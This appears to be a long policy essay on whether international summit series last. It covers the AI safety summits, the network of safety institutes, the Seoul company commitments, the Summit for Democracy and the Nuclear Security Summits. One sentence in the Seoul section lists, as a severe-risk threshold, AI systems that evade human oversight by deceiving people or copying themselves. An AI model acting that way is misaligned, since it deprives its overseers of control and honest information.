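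The official list of endorsers, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and every past or future host of the series. Lower figures in the press come from earlier counts. The total was 88 on 21 February and reached 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

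The two governments that had refused to sign in Paris signed in New Delhi. The text probably made this easier. Under each of the seven themes, the endorsers "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful uses for others to copy, or a network of scientific institutions. They also affirm respect for national sovereignty. They come closest to the subject of Bletchley in a paragraph on secure and trusted AI, where they praise voluntary measures led by industry and introduce a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks.

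The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It also has no mention of the earlier summits, the scientific report or the next host, so someone who read only this text would not learn that it belonged to a series.

This fits the model by Stone and colleagues, in which more countries participate as members promise less. Two of the most important governments did not sign the Paris statement, which called for more governance, but both signed the New Delhi text, which required almost nothing of them. Two summits are too few to prove a pattern, and other things had changed between them. The American government may have valued good relations with India for reasons unrelated to AI, and neither government has to explain why it signs something harmless.

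### The scientific report and the institutes

Besides the hosts' declarations, the summit series includes two projects that governments began in 2023 and 2024 and that continue between meetings. These projects are the best place to look for a small group of countries doing work that the changing list of hosts would hide.

Britain proposed the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley. Around 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They sorted the risks into malicious use, such as manipulating public opinion; malfunctions, including loss of control over an AI system; and systemic effects, such as those on jobs and privacy. Thirty countries, including Britain, China and the United States, have representatives on an advisory panel, as do the UN, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. But a single government department, Britain's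 Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, provides the operational support, according to Rachovitsa.

Britain therefore runs the report, and thirty countries advise on it. This arrangement resembles Olson's description of an unequal group, and it works well as long as Britain wants the report. If the department withdrew its support, another government would have to volunteer, but each would probably prefer to leave it to others.

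The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was formed in 2024 so that its members could pool resources and test AI systems together. By late 2025 seven countries had followed Britain in setting up institutes: the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. The network has no large staff of its own, so joint tests depend on the institutes that lend people to it. Rachovitsa considers the British institute the only well-resourced one and credits it with leading or co-leading many of the network's activities. The United States chaired the network in early 2025, as Ó hÉigeartaigh noted after the Paris summit.

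Both leading members then renamed their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and in June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Rachovitsa argues that the new names reflect a narrower mission. In this account, AI security means protecting systems and infrastructure from attackers, while AI safety covers every kind of risk to people and society, including accidental ones. The British institute removed references to "societal impacts" from its public materials, and the US standards agency told partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the list of skills it expected of them.

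Much of this evidence concerns vocabulary, and an institute can keep doing the same research under a different name. The two countries' actions in the network are more informative. They proposed renaming it too, but the other members refused. Although both countries had made the same change of language at home, the United States then stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain took part in both and helped to lead them. The director of South Korea's institute responded to the tensions by saying that the members were doing science and that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

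The tests are probably the best evidence so far on the strong claim. The United States, which chaired the network and is home to many of the leading AI companies, stopped taking part, and the others went ahead twice without it. In a k-group, losing a necessary supporter should have given the rest a reason to stop. Either the United States was not necessary, or Britain valued the tests enough to make up for its absence.

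This evidence is limited to two exercises, and a joint test may be worth less without the country where companies build many of the most capable systems. Most importantly, only one of the two leaders left. As of November 2025, Rachovitsa thought it uncertain whether Britain would keep contributing to tests on subjects other than security, and asked whether other states would fill the gap left by its change of policy. The network has only one well-resourced institute, so it is hard to see which state could do so quickly.

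### Who has been the vanguard

Britain led in 2023, with support from the United States. Britain hosted the summit, proposed the scientific report and founded the first AI safety institute, and the American government founded the second. In 2024 South Korea and Britain ran the summit together, while the United States and Britain led the new network of institutes.

In 2025, hosting passed to a different group of governments. France and India ran the Paris summit and India ran the next one, with no founding government as co-chair. Switzerland and the Emirates have taken on the two after that. Meanwhile, Britain continued to support the scientific report and co-lead the tests. Since 2025, the series has therefore had two sets of leaders: governments that take turns hosting the summits, and a much smaller group, sometimes little more than Britain, that maintains the technical work.

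The claim that a few states do most of the work is therefore right about the technical side, where the same country appears year after year. It is doubtful about the hosting, because countries volunteered and the founders didn't have to keep hosting or recruit reluctant successors.

The summits have clearly continued, and so has the work begun at Bletchley, though more outside the summits than at them. There is much less sign of momentum on advanced AI. Seven companies agreed to outside testing around the time of the Bletchley summit, and 16 made commitments in Seoul. Ó hÉigeartaigh found no firm commitments in the leaked draft of the Paris statement, and the New Delhi Declaration contains none on advanced AI.

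Outside the declarations, companies also made voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Many of the companies that filed the first reports under a separate G7 scheme, which the OECD operates, were among the 16 from Seoul, according to Rachovitsa. Some of the follow-up has thus moved to the OECD, which has a permanent staff. The effort as a whole may have lost less momentum on advanced AI than the summits have.

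Velasco and colleagues warned in their July 2026 update that wider participation should not displace sustained work on the most advanced systems.

### The case for a wider summit

Many people would not call this a decline. The Bletchley summit was about dangers that a few rich countries found most urgent, and most governments weren't there. Tasioulas wrote that the Paris declaration reflected common concerns about AI's effect on human rights, inclusion, sustainability and especially the future of work, whereas earlier summits had focused on threats to human existence.

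The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) gives a fuller version of this view. It reports on an online workshop that the initiative, a coalition concerned with human rights in technology, held in May 2026 with an Indian university centre and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. More than 65 people from five regions took part. They credited the New Delhi summit with involving organisations from the developing world as no earlier summit had, and with laying foundations for access to AI resources and for AI in many languages. They wanted the summits to treat present harms as risks too, including biometric surveillance, the use of people's data without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water. African participants asked how poorer economies would get data and computing power after the declarations.

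The participants were mostly people who would gain from a more open summit, so their approval is unsurprising. But they asked for more than larger meetings, pointing out that an open invitation is worth little to organisations that can't get visas or afford the journey. They also wanted a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timetable for each. Here they agree with critics who think the summits have become too vague.

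When the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit, he urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control the governance of AI, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Governments that share his view have a political reason to see a series that depends less on Britain and the United States as an improvement, even if its declarations are weaker.

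Ó hÉigeartaigh reaches a compatible conclusion from an AI safety perspective. He argued after the Paris summit that steering the Indian summit back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because combining extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one meeting would set their supporters against one another and weaken the results for all of them. He wanted separate channels for the risks of advanced systems, with technical and security experts closely involved. He suggested that Britain and the United States start this work and then bring in allies, perhaps through the network of institutes. He also thought Washington would be more likely to support a narrower effort.

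On this view, it doesn't matter much that the summits have moved on, as long as the separate channel works. So far it has worked only partly, because the American government he was counting on left the joint tests.

The value of wider participation probably depends on the subject. A meeting to spread AI skills or agree on the use of people's data has little point without the countries concerned, so 90 endorsers are a real improvement on 28. But another 60 governments add little to testing the most advanced systems, because few of them have an institute and fewer still have a leading developer.

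### Preparations for Geneva

Switzerland volunteered to host. Its communications minister, Albert Rösti, had attended the Bletchley summit, and he raised the idea of a Swiss summit while he was in Paris in February 2025, four months before his government formally declared its intention to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council. At that stage, the government expected to cover the full cost from existing budgets and sponsors' contributions.

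The United Arab Emirates also volunteered early to host. By February 2026 it had secured the 2028 summit, so the next two hosts were publicly known before the New Delhi meeting ended.

The Emirates' role in their promised cooperation with Switzerland on the Geneva summit is less certain. The Emirati state news agency announced that the Emirates would co-chair the summit, in a report carried in Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). The official Swiss announcement, the Federal Council's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026), does not mention a co-chair, and neither do the council's plans of August 2026. The two governments may be describing the same arrangement differently. If the Emirates do share the chair, they will go from co-chair to host, as India did.

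The Swiss government has chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for everyone, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is therefore back among the official aims, though only as part of the second priority. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework is deliberately open enough to take account of new developments. Parmelin has said he wants the summit to deal with international law and commonly accepted global rules.

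Switzerland also has a host's usual motives, national pride and investment. At a forum in Bern in September 2026, Rösti said that after large states such as Britain, France and India, the Swiss could be a little proud to have their turn. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that his most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. Of the two halves of the summit's theme, innovation and trust, he expected business and research to supply most of the first and saw the state's role in the second. The budget is small and depends partly on sponsors, so the Swiss Federal Council has promised that their money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political results.

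Swiss officials have been more explicit about continuity than earlier hosts. According to the Global Network Initiative, they told the May 2026 workshop that they wanted to carry forward the series' work and results, and were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating other forums. The most relevant of these was the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meeting, in Geneva in July, attracted several thousand people from more than 170 countries. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Rösti announced at the meeting the dates of the Swiss summit. He also said that the summit would press for everyone, including developing countries, to take part in AI, and would try to connect rule-making with science and practical use.

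The summits offer wide participation and voluntary principles, but a UN meeting now includes even more countries, which weakens one argument for the summits. The early summits had a clearer role because they brought a small number of governments together with the leading companies to discuss a subject that few other forums covered.

India is still involved as the previous host. Parmelin returned to New Delhi in the autumn and called India a key partner for Geneva, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The Swiss have invited others to organise preparatory events under the name Road to Geneva, and Indian and Swiss officials held one in Bengaluru with researchers and companies. The Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* (2026), published on 2 December, lists its subjects as data sharing, data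 centres' energy use, and access to computing. These subjects continue the New Delhi agenda and do not include the testing of advanced AI systems.

Japan may host the summit after the Emirates' in 2028. Swiss officials said in May 2026 that Japan had expressed interest in hosting a future summit, and 2029 is the first free year. Japan has its own AI safety institute, as do South Korea, France and India, whereas neither Switzerland nor the Emirates appears on Rachovitsa's list. A Japanese summit would return the meetings to a host government that also takes part in the technical work.

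## The UK–South Korea accord and the summits held in Seoul

In 2024 South Korea hosted summits in three series, on advanced AI, military AI and democracy. Britain had promised to cooperate on all three in the Downing Street Accord, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol signed on 22 November 2023. Both men had lost office by the middle of 2025, so the accord gives some idea of how long such promises last after the leaders who made them leave office.

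### Three summits in a long document

The UK government's text of the agreement, *The Downing Street Accord*, describes it as "a political document". It is not a treaty, and most of it is not about summits. The two governments agreed to work towards a defence cooperation memorandum, to enforce sanctions on North Korea with joint patrols, and to hold joint meetings of their foreign and defence ministers. They also planned to renegotiate their free trade agreement, make semiconductor supplies more reliable, and cooperate on offshore wind and nuclear power.

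Three of the accord's more than thirty commitments mention summits, and only one of them made Britain a host. In that one, the two governments would "endeavour to collaborate" on the international governance of AI, including by co-hosting a "mini, virtual" AI safety summit. Britain also welcomed South Korea's plan to host the 2024 military AI summit and would "explore opportunities to provide support". The two governments also promised to cooperate on the third Summit for Democracy.

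None of the three clauses has a budget or a list of tasks. Other parts of the accord are more specific. Trade negotiations were to start that same month, a dialogue on supply chains by the end of 2023, and a dialogue between the finance ministries by the end of 2024. The negotiators probably spent most of their time on subjects other than the summits.

### What the accord added

South Korea was going to host all three summits even without the accord. President Joe Biden and Yoon had announced the democracy summit in March 2023, according to Kazinform's *Yoon, Biden announce S. Korea to host 3rd Summit for Democracy*, and the accord treats the military AI summit as settled. On the first day of the Bletchley meeting, three weeks before the accord, the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) made public South Korea's agreement to co-host the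 AI summit.

South Korean officials were also preparing for the meeting before the accord. On 8 November, in *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), the Ministry of Science and ICT described the meeting as an interim review of developments since Bletchley and said it would also discuss the agenda for the next full summit. The ministry expected to work with the foreign ministry on the meeting.

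The same announcement suggests why South Korea wanted to host. The ministry reported that many countries had asked its delegation for meetings and hoped that South Korea would lead on international norms. Its minister, Lee Jong-ho, promoted low-power AI chips, and the delegation asked for support for Busan's bid to host the 2030 World Expo. In Olson's terms, South Korea was already receiving the private reward for hosting six months before the AI summit.

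The accord may still have helped in three ways. First, it put the two leaders' names to a plan that a government spokesperson had announced for South Korea at Bletchley. That made the plan more embarrassing to cancel, though probably only slightly, since 28 countries already knew about it.

On the same day, Lee and his British counterpart, Michelle Donelan, signed the *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership* (2023), which set up a channel between their ministries, with a yearly forum and separate working arrangements for each policy area. The partnership is not legally binding, each side normally pays its own costs, and either can leave with six months' notice. Donelan and Lee were to co-host the ministers' day of the Seoul summit, so the officials preparing it worked for ministries that now had a standing relationship. But the partnership's text does not mention the AI summits. For work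 on AI in international forums, it refers to the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI.

The third possible benefit was that the summit was linked to other interests. If Britain had lost interest in the Seoul summit, it would have let down a government with which it was also discussing trade, reactors and defence exports. Keohane's argument about repeated dealings applies more strongly here than between governments that meet only at summits. This seems the most plausible of the three benefits, but there is no way to observe it because neither government tried to back out.

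The AI summit would very likely have taken place without the accord. Britain and South Korea were already close, which made it easy to sign the accord and to run a summit together.

### The AI Seoul Summit

The "mini virtual summit" grew into a two-day event on 21 and 22 May 2024. Yoon and Sunak co-chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day, and Lee and Donelan co-hosted ministers in Seoul on the second. Britain put Imran Shafi, its director of AI policy, and Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's AI adviser, in charge of its preparations, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* (2024). South Korea provided the venue. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* reports that the South Korean foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum there on the second day, with mostly the same participants.

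Britain and South Korea divided the work sensibly. Britain contributed its experience from Bletchley and its AI safety institute, while South Korea brought the meeting to Asia and handled most of the local organisation. It is harder to tell who led the negotiations. The official announcements credit both governments with the results but do not identify who wrote the first drafts, which a reader would need to know to apply Koremenos's definition of leadership.

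The hosts also added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Yoon presented this in his opening speech as an expansion of the discussion, while CSIS saw some merit in the criticism that it diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive. Safety was still the first priority in Seoul, and France later broadened the agenda much more. But the broadening began while Britain was co-host, so later hosts with other priorities were not solely responsible for it.

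The leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union signed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They supported the creation of AI safety institutes and, in an annex, said they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to the network of institutes. They also said they looked forward to the next summit in France. CSIS considered the growing number of institutes one of the main results, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had by then announced their own.

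A wider group, 27 countries and the EU, signed the ministers' statement. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. Examples included AI systems that could meaningfully help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and systems that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers wanted proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit, but the main statement from Paris contains no such thresholds.

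Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. Britain and South Korea got China to send government representatives and join the talks on safety, but could not get it to sign the statement, which was the most specific text the summits had produced so far. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), an account of British AI policy, points out that China did sign the Paris statement the following year.

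### What became of the companies' promises

The best-known result of the summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed. The signatories included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Zhipu AI from China, two firms from the Emirates, and Naver and Samsung from South Korea. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measured severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep the risk below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

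The deadline passed in February 2025. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites a tracker run by civil society groups, which found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them, and six had fallen short.

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR counted twelve published frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) agrees and adds that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. In METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the twelve frameworks come from the original 16 companies. IBM had only summarised its existing practices. Samsung, one of the host country's two signatories, had published a framework for AI that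 runs on its devices, which did not quite meet its commitment.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that the Seoul commitments were modelled on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The summit therefore prompted at most seven of the ten frameworks published by the original signatories, and some of those seven might have been published anyway.

A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The standard is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that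 a company would score 54% if it matched the best of its peers on each criterion, so most could have scored much higher without devising new practices.

The vagueness matters most for the promise to stop. Under many of the frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without a set limit it is hard to show that a company has accepted too much.

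Some companies have since retreated further. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Several reviewers were already prominent critics of the industry, so their grades call for some caution. But it is easier to check whether a company has removed a commitment from a published policy than to check a grade, and Stelling and colleagues found the same tendency a year earlier.

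The promises' one lasting effect was to make safety frameworks normal enough for lawmakers to require them. Any enforcement now comes from lawmakers in Europe and California. Companies can use a framework to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

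### The Summit for Democracy

The United States held the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021 as one of Biden's main foreign policy initiatives. About 110 countries took part, and about 120 joined the second in March 2023, according to an article by Yoo Yeon Gyeong on the South Korean foreign ministry's website. The United States co-hosted the second summit with Costa Rica, the Netherlands, South Korea and Zambia, as International IDEA's *Supporting the Summits for Democracy* records.

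South Korea hosted the third Summit for Democracy in Seoul from 18 to 20 March 2024, in partnership with Denmark and Kenya, with AI as a leading theme. Around 300 delegates attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Nascent Summit for Democracy Turns Attention to AI* (2024), and Canada announced more than C$30 million for new projects. The British deputy prime minister also attended, according to IRIA's *Highlights from the Third Summit for Democracy hosted by South Korea* (2024). But participants' commitments varied in specificity, and some delegates from earlier summits were still asking governments to follow up on past promises.

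The series then stopped. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and his administration ended most American funding for democracy abroad. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Youngs and Carothers (2026), found that no government had offered to help continue Biden's summits.

This is the clearest support so far for the strong form of the claim, that a series ends when its leading state withdraws. Five governments on four continents had shared the hosting in 2023, and a country other than the United States had run the most recent summit, but no other government took over the leading role. Governments that are happy to co-host a meeting with the United States may not want to run the series without it.

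South Korea was the obvious candidate to take over, but it was in no position to do so. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament impeached him. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025. Youngs and Carothers describe the new government as still supportive of democracy but more cautious abroad, with AI as its priority. The series lost its founder and its latest host within a few months, so it is impossible to say whether it would have survived losing only one of them.

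Britain did not take on the democracy summit either. Youngs and Carothers report that British diplomats see their country as a natural coordinator for democracies, but that the government has cut foreign aid to 0.3% of national income, with democracy programmes losing a disproportionate share. Some governments were still willing to organise meetings about democracy, but did not want to organise this one. Switzerland tried to position itself as a convener of democracies in 2025. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Spain and Uruguay had started their own group in late 2024, but it consisted of centre-left governments with few resources, and by April 2026 it looked more like a regular gathering of left-wing parties.

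### After Sunak and Yoon

Sunak called a general election on the second day of the AI Seoul Summit and lost it in July. By the accord's second anniversary, political opponents had replaced both leaders who signed it.

The bilateral relationship easily survived the first change of government. In *Is the UK–South Korea Strategic Partnership Living Up to its Promise?*, a RUSI review of the accord's first year, Sang Hun Seok found that the new Labour government assessed the main threats much as its predecessor had. The two navies had patrolled together to enforce sanctions on North Korea, the armies had agreed on regular exercises, and the national security offices had started a dialogue on economic and cyber security. Seok thought the partnership still lacked a signature project that would make it visible to the public, such as the fighter aircraft that Britain is developing with Japan.

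The Digital Partnership continued under the two new governments, whose ministers led its second forum in Seoul on 16 December 2025. The joint statement, *UK-Republic of Korea Digital Partnership Forum* (2025), covers exchanges on 6G standards, a semiconductor forum, and a British trade mission of AI companies. The British and South Korean AI institutes were still working closely together and planned joint projects on new safety and security risks.

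They did this through the network of AI safety institutes, named in the statement as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Other members had earlier refused a British and American proposal to rename the network, but by December 2025 its name no longer included the word "safety". South Korea, whose institute had defended the original purpose, was also using the new name.

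The statement does not mention the AI summits, although the two governments had once run one together, had just spent a day discussing AI, and knew the New Delhi summit was only two months away. The governments may have discussed that summit privately, and both later endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, but their public agenda had moved to investment, research and technical cooperation.

The accord's apparent durability is weak evidence that two states can sustain a summit series. Its three summit promises concerned particular events, all of which took place by September 2024, while Yoon was still president. Only the military AI summit came after the change of government in London, and Britain kept its promise by co-hosting it. Nobody had promised anything about later summits, so later governments had no commitments to keep or break.

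### Britain and France on hacking tools

Britain has also worked with France on a longer project, the Pall Mall Process, which the two governments launched in London in February 2024. It deals with the market in commercial hacking tools, including spyware that governments buy to break into phones. The main result of their second conference, held in Paris in April 2025, was a voluntary *Code of Practice for States*. Just over twenty governments supported it at first.

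Here Britain and France stayed in charge and took turns hosting. Neither had to persuade a new host to care about the subject, and the work begun in London continued in Paris even though Britain had changed government in between. Two months before the Paris meeting, France had hosted the AI summit and moved it away from safety, so it seems to be a more reliable partner when it has helped choose the subject.

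An obvious weakness of the arrangement is that suppliers outside the group can sell what those inside refuse to sell. Israel, for example, is home to some of the best-known spyware companies and did not endorse the London declaration or the Paris code. An agreement to restrain a market is therefore closer to Schelling's example of the whaling limit than to the lighthouse, and two committed governments can keep meetings going for years without solving this problem.

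### What two hosts can and cannot do

Co-hosting makes a summit series easier to start. In the earlier numerical example, prestige made two supporters enough to sustain a series that neither would have supported alone. But if an election causes either to leave, the other has no reason to continue unless a new supporter joins.

In Carvalho and colleagues' model, two equal leaders each leave the work to the other. Seoul avoided this problem because the hosts assigned named people to each session and had only six months to prepare, so it would have been obvious who had failed to do their part. A standing partnership with no deadline would be more likely to have this problem.

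It also matters which two countries share the work. In Seoul, South Korea had help from the UK, the previous host, and this kept safety high on the agenda. In Paris, France worked with India, the next host, as Switzerland may now be doing with the Emirates. Neither the UK nor South Korea was therefore a co-chair in Paris, where it could have asked about earlier promises. France had signed the Seoul texts but had not helped organise the summit where the companies made their commitments.

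Adding France as a third co-host in Seoul might have helped, since its officials would have known exactly what was due in Paris. But it might have made no difference, because President Macron wanted a summit about investment and neither Britain nor South Korea could stop him.

The two hosts had even less power over the companies. Only Naver, Samsung and Google's DeepMind division were based in either country. Britain and South Korea could offer companies good publicity in return for a promise, and that was enough to get 16 of them to sign. After the summit, the hosts had no comparable reward for companies that kept the promise.

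## The Nuclear Security Summits, 2010 to 2016

The United States started the Nuclear Security Summits, hosted the first and last, and ended the series after six years. The summits focused narrowly on stopping terrorists from getting highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, the materials needed to build a nuclear bomb. Governments made hundreds of specific pledges and carried out many of them. The last summit was ten years ago, long enough to see how much of the work continued without the summits.

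President Barack Obama announced the plan in Prague in April 2009, along with a promise to secure all vulnerable nuclear material in the world within four years. Laura Holgate, in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, recalls that when she joined the White House staff that August, she received a thin file and the job of designing the summit. South Korea and the Netherlands hosted the second and third meetings before the series returned to Washington. Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly (2018), in *The Nuclear Security Summits*, a study for two American arms control groups, give these figures:

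| Summit | Date | Countries | National commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | Over 70 |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | Over 100 |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | Over 100 |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | Over 100 |

### Why the summits needed presidents

According to Holgate, governments already knew how to protect nuclear material, but too few leaders had been willing to make the difficult and often expensive decisions. A president about to meet Obama in front of the world's press would want something to announce. *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey, 2016) quotes Gary Samore, who managed the summits during Obama's first term, as saying that their main value was to create "an action forcing event". Many uranium removals were already planned and waiting for final approval, and officials signed because they had a fixed date to meet.

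The plan relied partly on Obama's popularity. In 24 countries that the Pew Research Center surveyed, confidence that the American president would do the right thing in world affairs rose by an average of more than 38 percentage points between 2008 and 2009. Foreign leaders wanted to be seen with him, so the summits offered what Olson calls a selective incentive to guests who brought pledges as well as to the host.

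The free-rider problem was also milder than in many other fields. Tobey points out that a country that guards its own uranium better becomes somewhat safer even if no other country does the same, and it loses nothing to its rivals. A country that cuts carbon emissions or gives up weapons on its own can put itself at a disadvantage. An AI company that delays a new model on its own may lose customers, so the success of the nuclear pledges doesn't mean similar pledges would work as well for AI.

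### From pledge to progress report

Preparations for each summit began with meetings of the sherpas, who spent much of their time on speaking order, delegation sizes and seating. Their deputies, the sous-sherpas, worked on the substance. Holgate, the American sous-sherpa, led the others in drafting the communiqué and identifying possible pledges. Meanwhile, American embassies asked governments what they would pledge, and offered technical help or political encouragement.

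At the summit, each leader could announce a "house gift", a step their own country would take. In 2010 these included ratifying treaties, opening training centres and paying into the nuclear security fund of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium.

Groups of countries began making joint pledges, called "gift baskets", at the 2012 summit in Seoul. Any participant could draft one and look for partners. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) counts 13 in 2012 and 14 in 2014, each with three to 35 signatories. The summit communiqué needed everyone's consent, which took months of negotiation and limited what it could include. With a gift basket, willing countries could go ahead without the rest.

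In 2014, the three host governments sponsored one of the most popular gift baskets. Countries that joined promised to write the intent of the IAEA's voluntary guidelines into their own rules and to accept peer reviews of their security. The IAEA then published the pledge as an information circular, which countries outside the summits could also join. Jordan, India and China joined later, bringing the total to 38.

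At the next summit, governments reported on what they had done. Most had treated such information as secret before the summits began. Before the Seoul meeting, governments rejected a proposal for a common reporting form, and some objected to reporting at all on promises that were not legally binding. More than 90 percent nevertheless submitted reports in 2012 and 2014. Each government chose what to include, so it could leave out a pledge it had not kept. Still, Cann and colleagues saw the reports become longer and clearer with practice.

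### How many pledges governments kept

Supporters most often quote the figure of 935 national commitments. Kutchesfahani and colleagues arrived at it mainly from governments' own progress reports, and sent drafts of their country profiles to embassies in Washington for comment. They did not check how fully countries had carried out the gift baskets, and they give no overall completion rate for the 935 commitments, which range from major steps, such as shutting down a reactor, to hosting a workshop.

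The figure of 935 also looks high, since the study's totals for each summit suggest a number closer to 400. The larger figure probably includes work that governments reported afterwards but had not promised. *New Report Assesses the Impact of the Nuclear Security Summits*, the Arms Control Association's press release for the study, calls the commitments "actions", which implies that governments had carried out all of them.

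The American government's count is smaller but includes a completion rate. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reports that participants made over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and had implemented more than three-quarters of them. They made nearly 90 more in 2016. For the first summit, Cann and colleagues counted 60 pledges and found that governments had fulfilled more than 90 percent by 2012. The official Nuclear Security Summit website lists over 70 pledges for the same meeting, so it was unclear even what counted as a pledge. All these figures come from the organisers or from groups that supported them. Even allowing generously for bias, the governments were much better at keeping their promises than the companies that made promises at the AI Seoul Summit.

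The removal of nuclear material is easier to verify than a promise to improve training. According to the White House, countries removed or diluted material from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons. Tobey reports that more than three tonnes were moved to secure storage in the United States or Russia. Cann and colleagues give a lower figure, over 1,500 kilograms, but their study ends in January 2016, so it probably leaves out the more than 500 kilograms that Japan gave up that year.

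Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from an earlier peak of more than 50 to 22. Most of that decline came before the summits. Cann and colleagues counted 32 such countries in 2010 and 24 at the end of 2015.

The summits also helped bring a treaty amendment into force. In 2005 governments had agreed to extend the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which mainly covered international transport, to civilian material in storage and use. Only 18 summit participants had ratified the amendment before the first meeting, and another 26 did so by early 2016. It took effect that May, with over 80 new ratifications since 2009, some from countries that never attended a summit.

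Much of this work was under way before Obama took office. By the end of 2008, American programmes had helped to convert 52 research reactors to safer fuel and removed nearly two tonnes of material. Conversions fell by half during the early summit years, from 18 in the previous five years to nine between 2009 and 2014, partly because the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert. Tobey, who reports these figures, worked on the earlier programmes under President George W. Bush and may be inclined to stress their achievements. But his account suggests that the summits accelerated an existing effort, especially where officials were waiting for approval. The summits did much less about military stocks, which made up about 83 percent of the world's weapons-usable material.

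### The guest list

American officials first wanted a summit of around 20 countries, small enough for a real discussion, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*. By the time it met, it had grown to 47. Ten-minute speeches from every leader would have taken about eight hours. Yet Bulgaria wanted to come and received no invitation, and Hungary, Denmark, Lithuania, Romania and Gabon had to wait until the second summit.

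The selection of participants made sense for the immediate task. Holgate says they held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. But they had trouble passing their work on to the IAEA, which had about 170 member states. Ministers met there in December 2016, eight months after the last summit, and produced a weak statement.

CSIS attributes this to the countries that had been left out, which refused to build on conclusions they had not helped reach. Summit participants became wary of even mentioning the summits in later proposals. Holgate disagreed, writing in an essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues that "essentially the same countries that had been most active in the Summits" were repeating old arguments about funding, military material and disarmament.

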